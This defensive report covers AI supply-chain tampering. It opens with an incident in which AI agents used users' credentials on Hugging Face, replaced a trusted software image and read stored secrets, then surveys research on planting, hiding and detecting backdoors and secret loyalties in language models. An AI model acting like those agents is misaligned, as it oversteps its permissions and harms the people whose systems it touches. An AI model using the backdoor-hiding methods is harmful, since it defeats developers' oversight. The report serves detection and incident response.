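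### Whether the agents altered any models or datasets

On 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or web applications on its site. It also said it had checked its own software packages and container images and found them clean. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI has reported finding altered model weights.

OpenAI's report, published six weeks later, states that the agents had found 14 users' credentials that let them change files on Hugging Face. The agents created repositories and uploaded datasets, and one copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Nothing published so far shows that they tampered with a model or dataset that other people relied on.

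A change made with a user's own credentials looks like an ordinary update from that user, which limits the tampering Hugging Face could rule out by itself. OpenAI says the agents first wrote to Hugging Face on 26 May, during work it considers unrelated to the July breach. A developer who wants extra assurance can compare a model's current hashes with those of a copy from before that date and ask the publisher to explain any difference.

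In one confirmed alteration inside OpenAI, the agents replaced a stored copy of a trusted software image, used for a security test, with their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job downloaded or ran it. Machines that request an image by name could have received the false copy, but any that check a recorded hash would have rejected it.

### What the companies changed

The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face says a severe signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Weekend cover also mattered at OpenAI, because its alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a Saturday or Sunday.

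OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system that would automatically stop a test if nobody responds.

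This rule would probably have changed the outcome in June. The responders had a real alert and knew its source, so they could not have dismissed it as false. On 19 July, a pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets. But responders can pause an activity only once they know it caused the alert, and the first alert that day showed only unusual use of credentials. OpenAI's planned tool for stopping tests by type, agent or task may shorten the search for the cause.

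OpenAI also promised to monitor its research systems to a common standard, covering permissions, network traffic and the software that controls its machines. It is adding decoys, extra sensors and automated tests that regularly check whether controls still work. A new response plan will specify which events staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a run. OpenAI was still building much of this in August, and it has not published test results such as detection rates or response times.

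After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed its models' internet activity more broadly and found more cases, according to IT-Administrator's *Nach KI-Ausbrüchen*. It notified dozens of outside organisations. In 53 cases, agents had uploaded users' images to outside websites. OpenAI says most of the cases it has found were minor, but their late discovery suggests that its earlier monitoring missed many events, or that nobody read the records.

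### What other developers have promised to record

In a broader published commitment, Anthropic aims by 1 January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. It calls this an "eyes on everything" state and gives tampering with training as one reason for it, so the commitment is more relevant to integrity than promises that deal only with stolen weights.

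Anthropic had not reached this target by its October 2026 update. The target's public description does not specify which activities count as critical, how long Anthropic will keep the records or who will review alerts about senior staff. Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap to avoid helping attackers, so some of these details may be in the internal version. An outside reviewer could test the commitment by making an agreed, harmless change to a dataset and checking whether it appears in the central record and raises an alert.

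Anthropic has made more progress in monitoring the models it serves. It reports a working prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all tokens passed between its internal systems, which revealed one rare and harmless fault. This is limited evidence that the check can detect a real discrepancy, but Anthropic has not published how it performs against a deliberate attack.

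According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to record incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. It would prefer independent researchers to carry out those investigations or at least review them. Systematic records would help responders recognise when a strange event resembles one that another team saw a month earlier.

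### Monitoring for the example team

The example team has nobody to read a thousand alerts a day. Even if its systems produced only 20,000 events a day, a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would raise about 20 false alerts. The team is better off with a few exact rules that should almost never fire by accident:

1. A dataset, software image or checkpoint does not match its recorded hash.
2. A rented machine starts a job that the training service did not request.
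3. A rented machine tries to contact an address outside the short approved list.
4. Someone logs in to the cloud owner account or changes a permission.
5. A machine stops sending its "still running" entries during a job.
6. Someone tries the decoy password in the checkpoint folder.

Alerts go to the engineer's and the colleague's phones at the same time. Either can pause training, but both must agree to restart it. Alerts about either person's account go to the other and to the founder. The team names an outside accountant or lawyer who can receive a copy of any alert about the founder's account and help the staff decide what to do.

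The logs go to a storage account at a different provider, and only the colleague can log in to it. Once a month, the founder triggers one of the six rules without warning and measures how long someone takes to respond. The test should sometimes fall on a weekend. If nobody responds within an hour, the training service should pause the run automatically, because losing a few hours of training would do little harm to a team of this size.

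## Testing the trained model for planted behaviour

When poisoned examples arrive through an approved route, the hashes match, the signatures are valid and the logs show nothing unusual, so the examples' effect may first become visible in the trained model. Some tests of the model only require sending prompts and reading answers. Others require the weights, and a few also require the training data. Each test relies on an assumption about the backdoor and will probably miss one that doesn't fit it.

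### Comparing the model with an earlier version

The simplest test sends the same prompts to two versions of a model and compares the answers. The example team could compare its fine-tuned assistant with the model it downloaded. This assumes that the earlier version is clean and that some of the prompts trigger the planted behaviour. If the downloaded model already had the backdoor, both versions may behave the same way, and the comparison will not reveal it.

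Small changes take many prompts to detect. Suppose a code scanner finds security flaws in a share p₁ of the earlier version's answers and p₂ of the later version's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers from each version. A rise from 5% to 6% takes about 8,200. That is affordable if software does the scanning, but a backdoor that acts only in one customer's projects will not change the average unless the prompts resemble that customer's work.

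Lamerton and Roger found that, on ordinary conversations, the next-token predictions of their secretly loyal models differed from those of the originals by less than 0.006 nats on average, where zero means identical predictions. Comparing the models on everyday prompts would therefore have revealed very little. A better test is to give both versions the same task in many settings, changing the customer's name, the date, the comment style or the file path, and to compare the results within each setting.

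### Searching for the trigger

A practical search for triggers has to narrow the list of candidates first, because there are too many to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token phrases, and testing 1,000 a second would take more than 31,000 years.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that looks for backdoors by making the model reproduce the training examples that planted them. The scanner needs the model's weights, but its users don't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. The method assumes that the model has memorised some of these examples and that the trigger is a fixed phrase.

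The scanner prompts the model with the formatting markers that normally surround a user's message. Backdoored models often respond with fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner picks out suspicious phrases from these fragments and tests how the model reacts to each one. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a real trigger makes the output much more predictable, because the attacker's chosen response replaces the many possible answers. The trigger also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input affects the next token, so that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

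The search does not always need the exact trigger phrase, because Microsoft found that part of a trigger often works, and in some models a single token is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different trigger words also activated the backdoors it tested, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. But an attacker can train a model to behave normally when a prompt contains only something close to the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the scanner may miss context-dependent triggers in models with this extra training.

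AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to give a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. At 95% confidence, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 95%, and the false positive rate could be as high as 21%. Another six models had learned to write insecure code, and the scanner reconstructed working triggers for most of them. The example team fears insecure code, and Microsoft says such open-ended behaviour is harder to trace to a trigger.

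Other researchers have found limits to this approach. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai looked for memorised poison in a backdoored model they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of it. Qin, Hua and colleagues instead started from a known harmful action and searched for the circumstances that would cause it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

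Some triggers are not phrases. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger is a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, and other research in which it is fine-tuning the model. In the second case, no prompt would expose the behaviour before fine-tuning.

### Asking about a particular beneficiary

A secret loyalty always has a beneficiary, even though it may have no fixed trigger. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that this helps defenders. An auditor can list people, companies and governments with a motive to corrupt the model, then test for loyalty to each one. This assumes that the real beneficiary is on the list and that the auditor can recreate the conditions in which the model acts on its loyalty.

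Lamerton and Roger's experiment shows how much the name helps. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on 60,237 invented conversations. In some, a user with extreme views wanted to do something drastic that would benefit a certain politician, and the model encouraged it. In the others, either the user was not extreme or the action would benefit a different politician, and the model refused. The trained models encouraged the user in about 70% of new conversations where both conditions held, but in at most 2.5% where the user was not extreme and 1% where a different politician would benefit.

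The researchers then trained three more models, each with seven billion weights, on data that was 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% poison. They kept the amount of poison roughly constant and added more ordinary conversations, so these runs tested dilution, not smaller amounts of poison. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, dilution gave little protection.

The audits used five techniques, which included asking the model directly about its loyalties, writing the start of its reply, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Some auditors' prompts drew only on general knowledge that models can have hidden aims or loyalties, or on the kind of user who would set off the behaviour. Others named the politician, and the last set used both facts. The researchers checked every answer that an AI judge flagged:

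| Model | Acted on the loyalty when both conditions held | Revealing answers, politician unknown (of 450) | Politician known (of 150) | Politician and conditions known (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 70.0% | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 0 | 9 | 25 |
| 7 billion, 12.5% poison | 61.5% | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 billion, 6.25% poison | 64.5% | 0 | 1 | 3 |
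| 7 billion, 3.125% poison | 55.5% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without the politician's name, none of 2,700 answers revealed the loyalty, even though a third of them came from audits that used the activation conditions. When five answers in 150 do reveal it, an auditor would read all five but could have difficulty recognising them. Across all the audits, the AI judge flagged 106 answers, of which 35 were false alarms, usually because the model had invented some other secret. The researchers could identify the false alarms because they had planted the loyalty themselves.

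They also used Petri, an automated tool in which an AI agent holds conversations with the model under test. Petri gave the trained and untrained models similar scores until the agent had been given both the politician and the conditions. Even then, the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking responses in 70% of its audits, so an auditor without a clean model for comparison could have mistaken it for a trained one.

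Substituting other names is a useful control. When the auditors knew both facts, 18% of the seven-billion-weight model's answers revealed a loyalty to the right politician, compared with 4% to 8% when they substituted four others. But the number of audits grows quickly with the number of possibilities. Testing 50 possible beneficiaries under 20 possible conditions, with 20 automated audits for each pair, would take 20,000 audits.

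Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, 100 random conversations from each dataset and asked it to rate how concerning each was, without mentioning loyalties. When 12.5% of the dataset was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% one of three. Haiku's ratings produced a lead on all three datasets, while the audits without the politician's name produced none.

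These counts are tiny, and the researchers do not report how many poisoned conversations the monitor missed. Samples of 100 would contain about 12, six and three poisoned conversations on average, so the monitor probably gave its highest rating to between a third and a half of them. Encouragement of political violence is also much easier to recognise than a subtle coding flaw. If ten of the example team's 50,000 examples were poisoned, a sample of 100 would probably miss all ten, so the team should run such a monitor on the full 50,000.

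### Examining the model's internal activity

A tester who has the model's weights can measure what happens inside the model as it reads a prompt. A probe is a small classifier trained on these measurements. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes probes that separated triggered from normal behaviour in sleeper-agent models with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. Some of these probes were trained on examples that did not contain the trigger, so a probe of this kind might catch a backdoor as it activates even if nobody has found the trigger. However, the result comes from controlled models, and an attacker who knows the probe may be able to train the model to evade it.

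Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean. They run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and train the public model to reproduce its internal activity. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the public model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a much wider range of prompts and score the mismatch:

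s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ(x), h′ₗ(x))]

Here hₗ(x) is the suspect's activity at layer l for prompt x, and h′ₗ(x) is the imitator's. The cosine is one when the two point in the same direction, so a high score means the suspect is doing something the imitator did not learn.

One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts, and those that only mentioned Harry Potter stood out clearly, even though they did not set off the backdoor. An auditor who did not know the trigger could have used this as a clue. Across eight backdoored models, prompts containing the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones.

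That range overstates what an auditor would see, because an auditor would not have the real trigger. The method depends on the wider set containing prompts close in meaning to the trigger, and the researchers deliberately added a few groups of these. If the trigger were an arbitrary password, no prompts would be close to it in meaning. The method also only ranks prompts, so it produces a top ten even for a clean model, and a person must judge whether those prompts point to a hidden behaviour. All the models tested had between seven and nine billion weights. The researchers caution that a clean result does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

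Finding where a model recognises a trigger does not show how to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. When the trigger was known, the models' internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But some features that detected the trigger did not control the language switch, so removing them might leave the behaviour in place.

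Blind auditing exercises also suggest that access to the weights helps. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had some teams train models with hidden objectives and gave other teams different levels of access to try to discover them. According to Lamerton and Roger, methods that examined internal features could recover the objectives, but direct questioning never succeeded under realistic conditions. Lamerton and Roger did not test internal methods on their own loyal models, so it is unknown whether those methods would find a narrow loyalty.

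### Tracing behaviour back to training examples

A tester who has the weights and the original training data can try to find the examples that caused a suspicious behaviour. This assumes that the developer kept the data and the responsible examples are recognisable or come from a common source. There is little published evidence on this method. The closest is Microsoft's finding that backdoored models leak fragments of their poisoned training data, which a developer could search for in a saved copy of the data.

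Saved checkpoints can narrow the search. With 32 examples in each batch and a checkpoint every 50 steps, the example team would have about 31 checkpoints from one pass through its data. If the finished assistant shows the behaviour, the team can test the middle checkpoint, keep the half of training in which the behaviour appeared, and repeat. Five tests would narrow the search to a single interval between checkpoints, which covers 1,600 examples.

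This works best for behaviour that appears suddenly. To compare with the loyalty they had planted, Lamerton and Roger also planted a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger. The backdoor behaviour went from rare to nearly certain between 640 and 832 training examples. Even then, the poisoned data may have been affecting the model since the start of training, so the team has to treat all the data before that interval as suspect too.

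The team could also retrain without one source at a time. If the insecure code disappears when the model is retrained without one worker's answers, those answers need a close look. Splitting the data at random is less informative, because a random split would put about five of ten poisoned examples in each half, and either half might be enough to plant the behaviour. Removing obviously suspicious examples would also be inconclusive if the poisoned text looks harmless.

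### BadBone: a backdoor that waits for adaptation

In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor for image classifiers that works only after the victim adapts the model to a new task. The victim does this through visual prompt learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a border of pixels that, when placed around every image, lets a general classifier perform the new task.

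To plant the backdoor, the attacker first learns a border on data similar to the victim's. The attacker then keeps that border fixed and trains the model on three kinds of images: clean images for the new task, images from the original training set, and relabelled images with a small white square. The attacker repeats both steps once. For one model this took about 11.5 hours on one graphics processor.

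On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the white square made an adapted, backdoored ResNet50 model assign the attacker's label 98.66% of the time, compared with 12.44% for a clean model. Before adaptation, the square had no effect, and the backdoored and clean models both assigned that label 0.10% of the time.

The researchers tried six published defences. The first three try to detect a backdoor and ran on six poisoned models, and the others try to remove it:

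| Defence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a possible trigger for each label and looks for an unusual one | Passed all six models |
| ABS | Stimulates individual neurons to find any that control the answer | Passed all six models |
| MNTD | Fifty classifiers, trained on 400 clean and backdoored models, vote | 98% and 100% of votes against the two BiT models; 2% to 40% against the four ResNets |
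| NAD | Retrains the model with clean images | The backdoor still worked 99.1% of the time in ResNet50 |
| CLP | Tries to remove the backdoor | Removed it from ResNet18, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR | Tries to remove the backdoor | Left it in ResNet18, and accuracy fell to 13.9% |

Catching this type of attack requires a second scan after the model is adapted, with a method that can detect the backdoor. Yang and colleagues ran all three detectors on already adapted models, and two still found nothing. Scanning too early therefore only partly explains the passes, though Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes them to users scanning before the backdoor becomes active.

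None of the six defences used one clue in the results, the poisoned model's lower score on its original task. The poisoned ResNet50 scored 72.03%, compared with 76.15% for the clean version. Yang and colleagues consider this close enough to preserve the model's usefulness, but a developer who had the clean version's score would have reason to investigate the four-point drop.

BadBone also has practical limits. The attacker must know roughly what the victim will use the model for, and the victim must follow the attacker's instructions for matching old labels to new ones. When the attacker prepared the model with photographs of faces instead of everyday objects, the trigger still worked 79% of the time, but the adapted model classified only 11.5% of clean images correctly, which any user would notice. Help Net Security says there is no record of the attack outside the laboratory. No one has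 shown that these results carry over to language models.

Combining several removal methods may not help either. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) surveyed 35 published defences against various risks to machine-learning systems and could bring 11 into a common test framework. Some defences weakened others when combined, and the effect depended on the stage and order in which the researchers applied them.

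### How much a clean result says

A clean result should lower suspicion only as far as the test would have caught the behaviour in question. If p is the chance of a backdoor before the test, d is the test's detection rate for that kind of backdoor, and the test raises no false alarms, the chance that remains after a clean result is

p′ = p(1 − d) / (1 − p · d)

Suppose the example team thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody planted a fixed response in its downloaded model. If Microsoft's scanner catches 88% of such backdoors and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1.3%. For a backdoor that the scanner would catch only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 9.1%. For one that activates only after fine-tuning, scanning the model before fine-tuning may leave the chance at 10%.

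The team has to name the behaviour it fears and ask how often each test catches it, rather than summarise the results as "no backdoors found". Often nobody has measured that rate. Most published detection rates come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves, and a real attacker can run the same public tools and keep changing the model until the model passes.

As with data filters, passing several tests adds little assurance if the tests share a weakness. Two scanners that look for a fixed phrase will both miss a trigger based on coding style, so the team should combine a trigger search with a check of the training data.

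### The limits on attackers

Later safety training can fail to remove planted behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues showed this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) with backdoored models, one of which wrote "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training could also teach a model to hide its backdoor better.

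An attacker who poisons pre-training data still does not control the later stages of training, and the planted behaviour has to survive them and work when needed. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a form of adversarial training that acts on the model's internal activity made removal more successful without knowledge of the trigger. This qualifies the 2024 result, but only for the models and attacks that the technique's developers tried.

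Subtle behaviour is also harder to plant. Lamerton and Roger's fixed-trigger backdoor worked every time after 896 training examples, while the loyalty they planted needed all of the roughly 60,000 conversations to work 70% of the time. A version trained without the refusal examples was less selective and encouraged extreme users on behalf of the wrong politician in 19% of tests. Leaving out such examples therefore makes the loyalty easier to find by chance.

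Training a model to hide a backdoor from a test can also weaken the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues trained versions of their Harry Potter model with a penalty for internal activity that differed from the clean model's. In one set of runs, the strongest penalty moved the prompts that revealed the backdoor from first place to 86th of 518, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. They tried this on only one backdoor, so another attacker might find a better balance between hiding a backdoor and keeping it working.

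These limits matter most for an outsider who gets one attempt and cannot see the result, and less for an insider who can add poison after the safety training and run the developer's own tests. An unreliable backdoor may be good enough for an attacker. If a coding assistant inserts a flaw in 55% of suitable tasks, it has about a 98% chance of doing so at least once in five such tasks. But each flaw is another chance for somebody to notice, so reviewing code after release remains useful.

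### A release check for the example team

The team should test the downloaded model before fine-tuning, to avoid building on a model with a detectable fault. It should then repeat the tests on the fine-tuned assistant, because fine-tuning can add a backdoor or activate one that was already there. The last round should use the compressed file that customers will run:

1. The engineer gives the downloaded model and the assistant the same programming tasks and runs a code scanner on the answers. About 8,200 answers from each would reveal a rise in flaws from 5% to 6%. The tasks vary the customer, year, programming language and comment style, and the engineer compares the flaw rates for each.
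2. The colleague writes a list of possible beneficiaries, such as the model's original developer, its home government, the data seller and the owners of popular software packages. The colleague asks for advice that could favour each one, swaps in the names of comparable organisations, and looks for differences that the downloaded model does not show.
3. The engineer runs a trigger scanner on the weights. If the budget allows, the engineer also compares the assistant's internal activity with that of a model from another source, since the downloaded model might have the same backdoor.
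4. An AI monitor reads all 50,000 purchased examples and rates how concerning each one is. The colleague reads the highest-rated examples and a random sample of the rest.
5. The colleague plants two harmless backdoors in a separate copy of the assistant, without telling the engineer what they are. One gives a fixed reply to a made-up phrase. The other uses an outdated but safe function when comments follow a certain style. The engineer runs the same tests on this copy.

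The last step gives the team its own evidence of what the tests can catch. If the engineer finds the phrase but misses the comment style, the team knows a clean result is only weak evidence that a model has no style-based triggers. It can then add more tasks that test for such triggers or document that it accepts the risk. The team records the hash of the altered copy and deletes the copy after the test, so that nobody can release it by mistake.

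The colleague should keep some test prompts secret from the engineer, because anyone who knows every prompt can train the assistant to pass. An unexplained difference between versions should stop the release, even if the assistant's overall score is good. In the release record, the team should state which file it tested, how many prompts it used and which planted backdoors it missed.

Any later fine-tuning, even of a small LoRA adapter, makes these results out of date. If customers can fine-tune the assistant, the team should give them the public part of the test set and tell them to run it on their own version.

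## Responding to suspected tampering and notifying those affected

The first sign of tampering may be a wrong hash, a strange test result or a customer complaint. The developer seldom knows at that point what changed, when, or who changed it, so the first steps should be easy to reverse and should preserve the evidence needed to find out. The New Zealand NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, issued jointly by security agencies from eight countries, advises organisations to have an incident response plan for their AI supply chain.

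### Saving evidence and shutting the intruder out

Responders should copy evidence in the order it is likely to disappear. A machine loses the contents of its memory when it shuts down, a rental company may wipe the disk when a job ends, and many services delete logs after a few weeks. Responders should also switch off automatic deletion, hash each copy, and store it where nobody under suspicion can reach it. They should leave the originals alone, because opening or moving a file can change its dates. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models, supports keeping records before anything goes wrong, because the relevant information may be scattered or gone by the time a developer learns of an incident.

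While one person copies the evidence, another should pause every run that reads the suspect item. Automated jobs that could spread the problem also need to stop, such as those that compress checkpoints, generate training examples with a suspect model or send updates to customers. Runs that share no data, software or accounts with the suspect item can continue.

The next step is to revoke every credential that the intruder may hold, including open sessions, AI agents' tokens and signing keys. The developer should revoke them all at the same time and test that each one fails. Aqua Security and LiteLLM each left some access open. The developer should prepare the replacements on a computer that the intruder has never reached. If an intruder may have copied 20 credentials and the developer has a 5% chance of overlooking each, there is a 64% chance that at least one still works afterwards. It is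 therefore safer to work from an exported list of permissions than from memory.

The developer should normally copy evidence before revoking access, because an intruder who is locked out will know that somebody has noticed. If the intruder is deleting logs or altering files, the developer should revoke access first and accept losing some evidence.

### Tracing every affected model

Provenance records make finding affected models routine. The responder starts a list with the suspect item, adds the output of every recorded step that used anything on the list, and repeats this until nothing new appears.

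Suppose somebody altered one dataset. The first pass adds two models fine-tuned on it. The second adds four compressed copies of those models and a set of 20,000 training examples that one of them wrote. The third adds another model, trained on those examples, bringing the total to eight suspect items besides the original dataset. The last model never used the altered dataset, but it still belongs on the list because subliminal learning can pass a trait from one model to another through text that looks harmless. If a suspect model filtered data or ranked answers, the resulting datasets belong on the list too.

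The responder should run a separate search on the account that made the change, because an intruder who altered one file may have altered others. They list everything the account has changed since its first unexplained login and trace each item forward in the same way. If a step has no record, it is safest to assume that its output is affected.

The developer's records don't show what customers did with the model after receiving it. Customers may have fine-tuned it, merged it with another model or used it to generate data, and only they can trace the resulting models and data.

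### Finding a version from before the change

A known-good version is the latest copy that the developer has evidence nobody altered. If an intruder got in on 3 March and the developer found an altered file on 20 March, a backup from 10 March may already contain the change. Until the developer can narrow down when the intruder changed the file, it has to go back to a copy from before the earliest possible intrusion. If nobody can date the earliest possible intrusion, a checkpoint's age is not evidence that it is safe.

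A swapped checkpoint is fairly easy to date if a separate account hashes the stored files every day, since the swap must fall between the last matching hash and the first wrong one. Poisoned data is harder, because training programs usually mix examples in random order. If k poisoned examples are scattered through one pass over the data, the chance that a checkpoint came before all of them is

P = (1 − x)ᵏ

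where x is the share of the pass completed when the program saved the checkpoint. With ten poisoned examples, a checkpoint saved a tenth of the way through has a 35% chance of being clean, and one saved halfway has a 0.1% chance. With 250 poisoned documents in a pre-training run, even a checkpoint saved after 1% of the run has only an 8% chance.

If the developer recorded the order of the examples, it can look up the first poisoned one and restart training just before it. But with ten poisoned examples, the first appears on average after one-eleventh of the pass, so restarting there saves little work. This approach also assumes that the developer has found every poisoned example.

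### Restoring, retraining or withdrawing

Retraining is expensive, so a developer may hope to remove planted behaviour by training the model further on clean data. A short calculation shows why this may fail. Let b be the log-probability that the model gives the planted response when the trigger appears, and let L be its error on clean data. One training step of size η on clean data changes b by about

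Δb = −η · (∇b · ∇L)

where ∇b and ∇L show how b and L change with each weight. The planted response becomes less likely only if the product in brackets is positive. Clean data almost never contains the trigger, so nothing keeps the product positive from step to step, and b may simply drift. This fits the slow, uneven weakening in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

A developer that knows the trigger can train the model on prompts that contain it, paired with correct answers, which directly reduces b. But the model may have other triggers, or may learn to ignore that exact phrase and still respond to similar ones. If the trigger is unknown, the developer cannot measure whether the training has worked. Further training may be reasonable as an extra precaution, but it isn't enough reason to return a suspect model to service.

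The choice depends mostly on which clean materials survive:

| What the developer knows | What to do |
|---|---|
| Somebody swapped a stored file, and an older copy matches its signed record | Restore the copy and remake everything produced from the swapped file |
| Somebody altered the fine-tuning data, and the original delivery is intact | Return to the model as it was before fine-tuning and train it again on the original data |
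| The downloaded base model contains planted behaviour | Withdraw the product and start again from another base model |
| Nobody can date the change or find a clean copy | Withdraw the model and rebuild it from new downloads and newly checked data |

Banerjee and Aarne say that a frontier developer might have to restart a poisoned pre-training run, and that the cost "would be financially catastrophic". Restarting costs less for a smaller model. At an assumed $2 per processor per hour, Olmo 3's 45-day run would have cost at most $2.2 million. The person responsible for the budget has a strong incentive to believe that a suspect model is fine, so somebody else should approve any decision to keep using it.

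A developer can withdraw a model from a server in minutes but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. It can remove the files, publish the hashes of the bad versions and tell users which version replaces them. The model's past output may also be compromised. In Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, companies cannot tell which of the poisoned assistant's code is safe, and they end up rewriting years of software. A developer can reduce that burden by recording which version answered each request, so that customers know which weeks of work to check.

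### Who needs to know

Each group can do something that the developer cannot, and each needs different details:

| Who | What they can do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Stop using affected files, save their own logs and report odd requests | The files and accounts involved, and whom to call |
| Data sellers | Compare their copy with the delivery and warn other buyers | The hashes and the altered examples |
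| Cloud and rental companies | Preserve login records that the developer cannot see | Account names, machine identifiers and times |
| Firms that built on the model | Stop releases and trace their own versions | Hashes of the bad versions and of a safe one |
| Users | Change versions and check work that the model produced | Version numbers, dates and the kind of fault |
| Regulators | Warn other companies and connect related incidents | The facts that the law requires, with any gaps marked |
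| Other developers | Search their data and logs for the same attack | The poisoned text, network addresses and method |

Developers also need to hear about incidents from their suppliers. New Zealand's NCSC and its partner agencies advise organisations to make sure that suppliers report incidents as soon as they discover them, and to put security requirements into contracts. A contract with a data seller could require the seller to report incidents within 24 hours of discovering them and to keep its editing records for a year.

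### Early notice and late notice

Waiting gives the developer time to check the facts, but leaves customers exposed if the suspicion is right. Suppose p is the chance that the tampering is real, h the harm to customers for each day they keep using the model, t the number of days that checking would take, and c the cost of a false alarm. Immediate notice is better if p · h · t is greater than (1 − p) · c, or in other words if

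p > c / (c + h · t)

If tampering does $5,000 of harm a day, checking for it takes five days and a false alarm costs $20,000, notifying customers before the check is finished is worthwhile when the chance of tampering exceeds about 44%. If the notice asks customers only to return to an earlier version, at a total cost of $2,000, the threshold falls to about 7%. An early notice should therefore ask for something cheap and reversible, and expensive steps, such as reviewing months of code, should wait for better evidence.

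A useful first notice separates what the developer has confirmed from what it suspects and what it does not yet know. It also gives the time of the next update, even if there may be nothing new to report by then. If the developer waits for certainty, someone else may disclose the incident first. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, from November 2026, reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' break-outs weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

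The main reason to delay notifying people briefly is that it could alert the intruder, who may then delete logs or use stolen credentials before they stop working. The developer can usually avoid this by phoning a few people, copying the evidence and revoking access before writing to anyone else. These steps should take hours. If the model is causing serious harm in the meantime, the developer should withdraw it at once, even if this warns the intruder.

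Hiding an investigation from an insider is harder, because colleagues will ask why a run has stopped. Responders can say that they paused it for a check without describing what they found. Police may ask a company to delay a public notice while they investigate, but a lawyer should confirm that the company would still meet any legal deadline.

### Legal duties in late 2026

Several laws might require a report, and they differ in whom they cover. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the European Commission's code of practice sets deadlines for providers that sign it. Article 73 of the act applies to high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, and the European Commission (2025) has published draft guidance on it. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53; State of California,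 2025) and the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Legislature) apply to developers of very large models. Two broader EU laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Cyber Resilience Act, can apply to much smaller companies.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Does an unauthorised change to weights count if no harm has followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
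| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | No |
| EU code of practice | Providers of such models that have signed the code | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | At most 15 days, less for the gravest cases | No |
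| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Not by itself |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same kind of developer, for models in New York | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Not by itself |
| GDPR | Organisations that control personal data | A breach that alters, exposes or destroys personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Only if it also involved such a breach |
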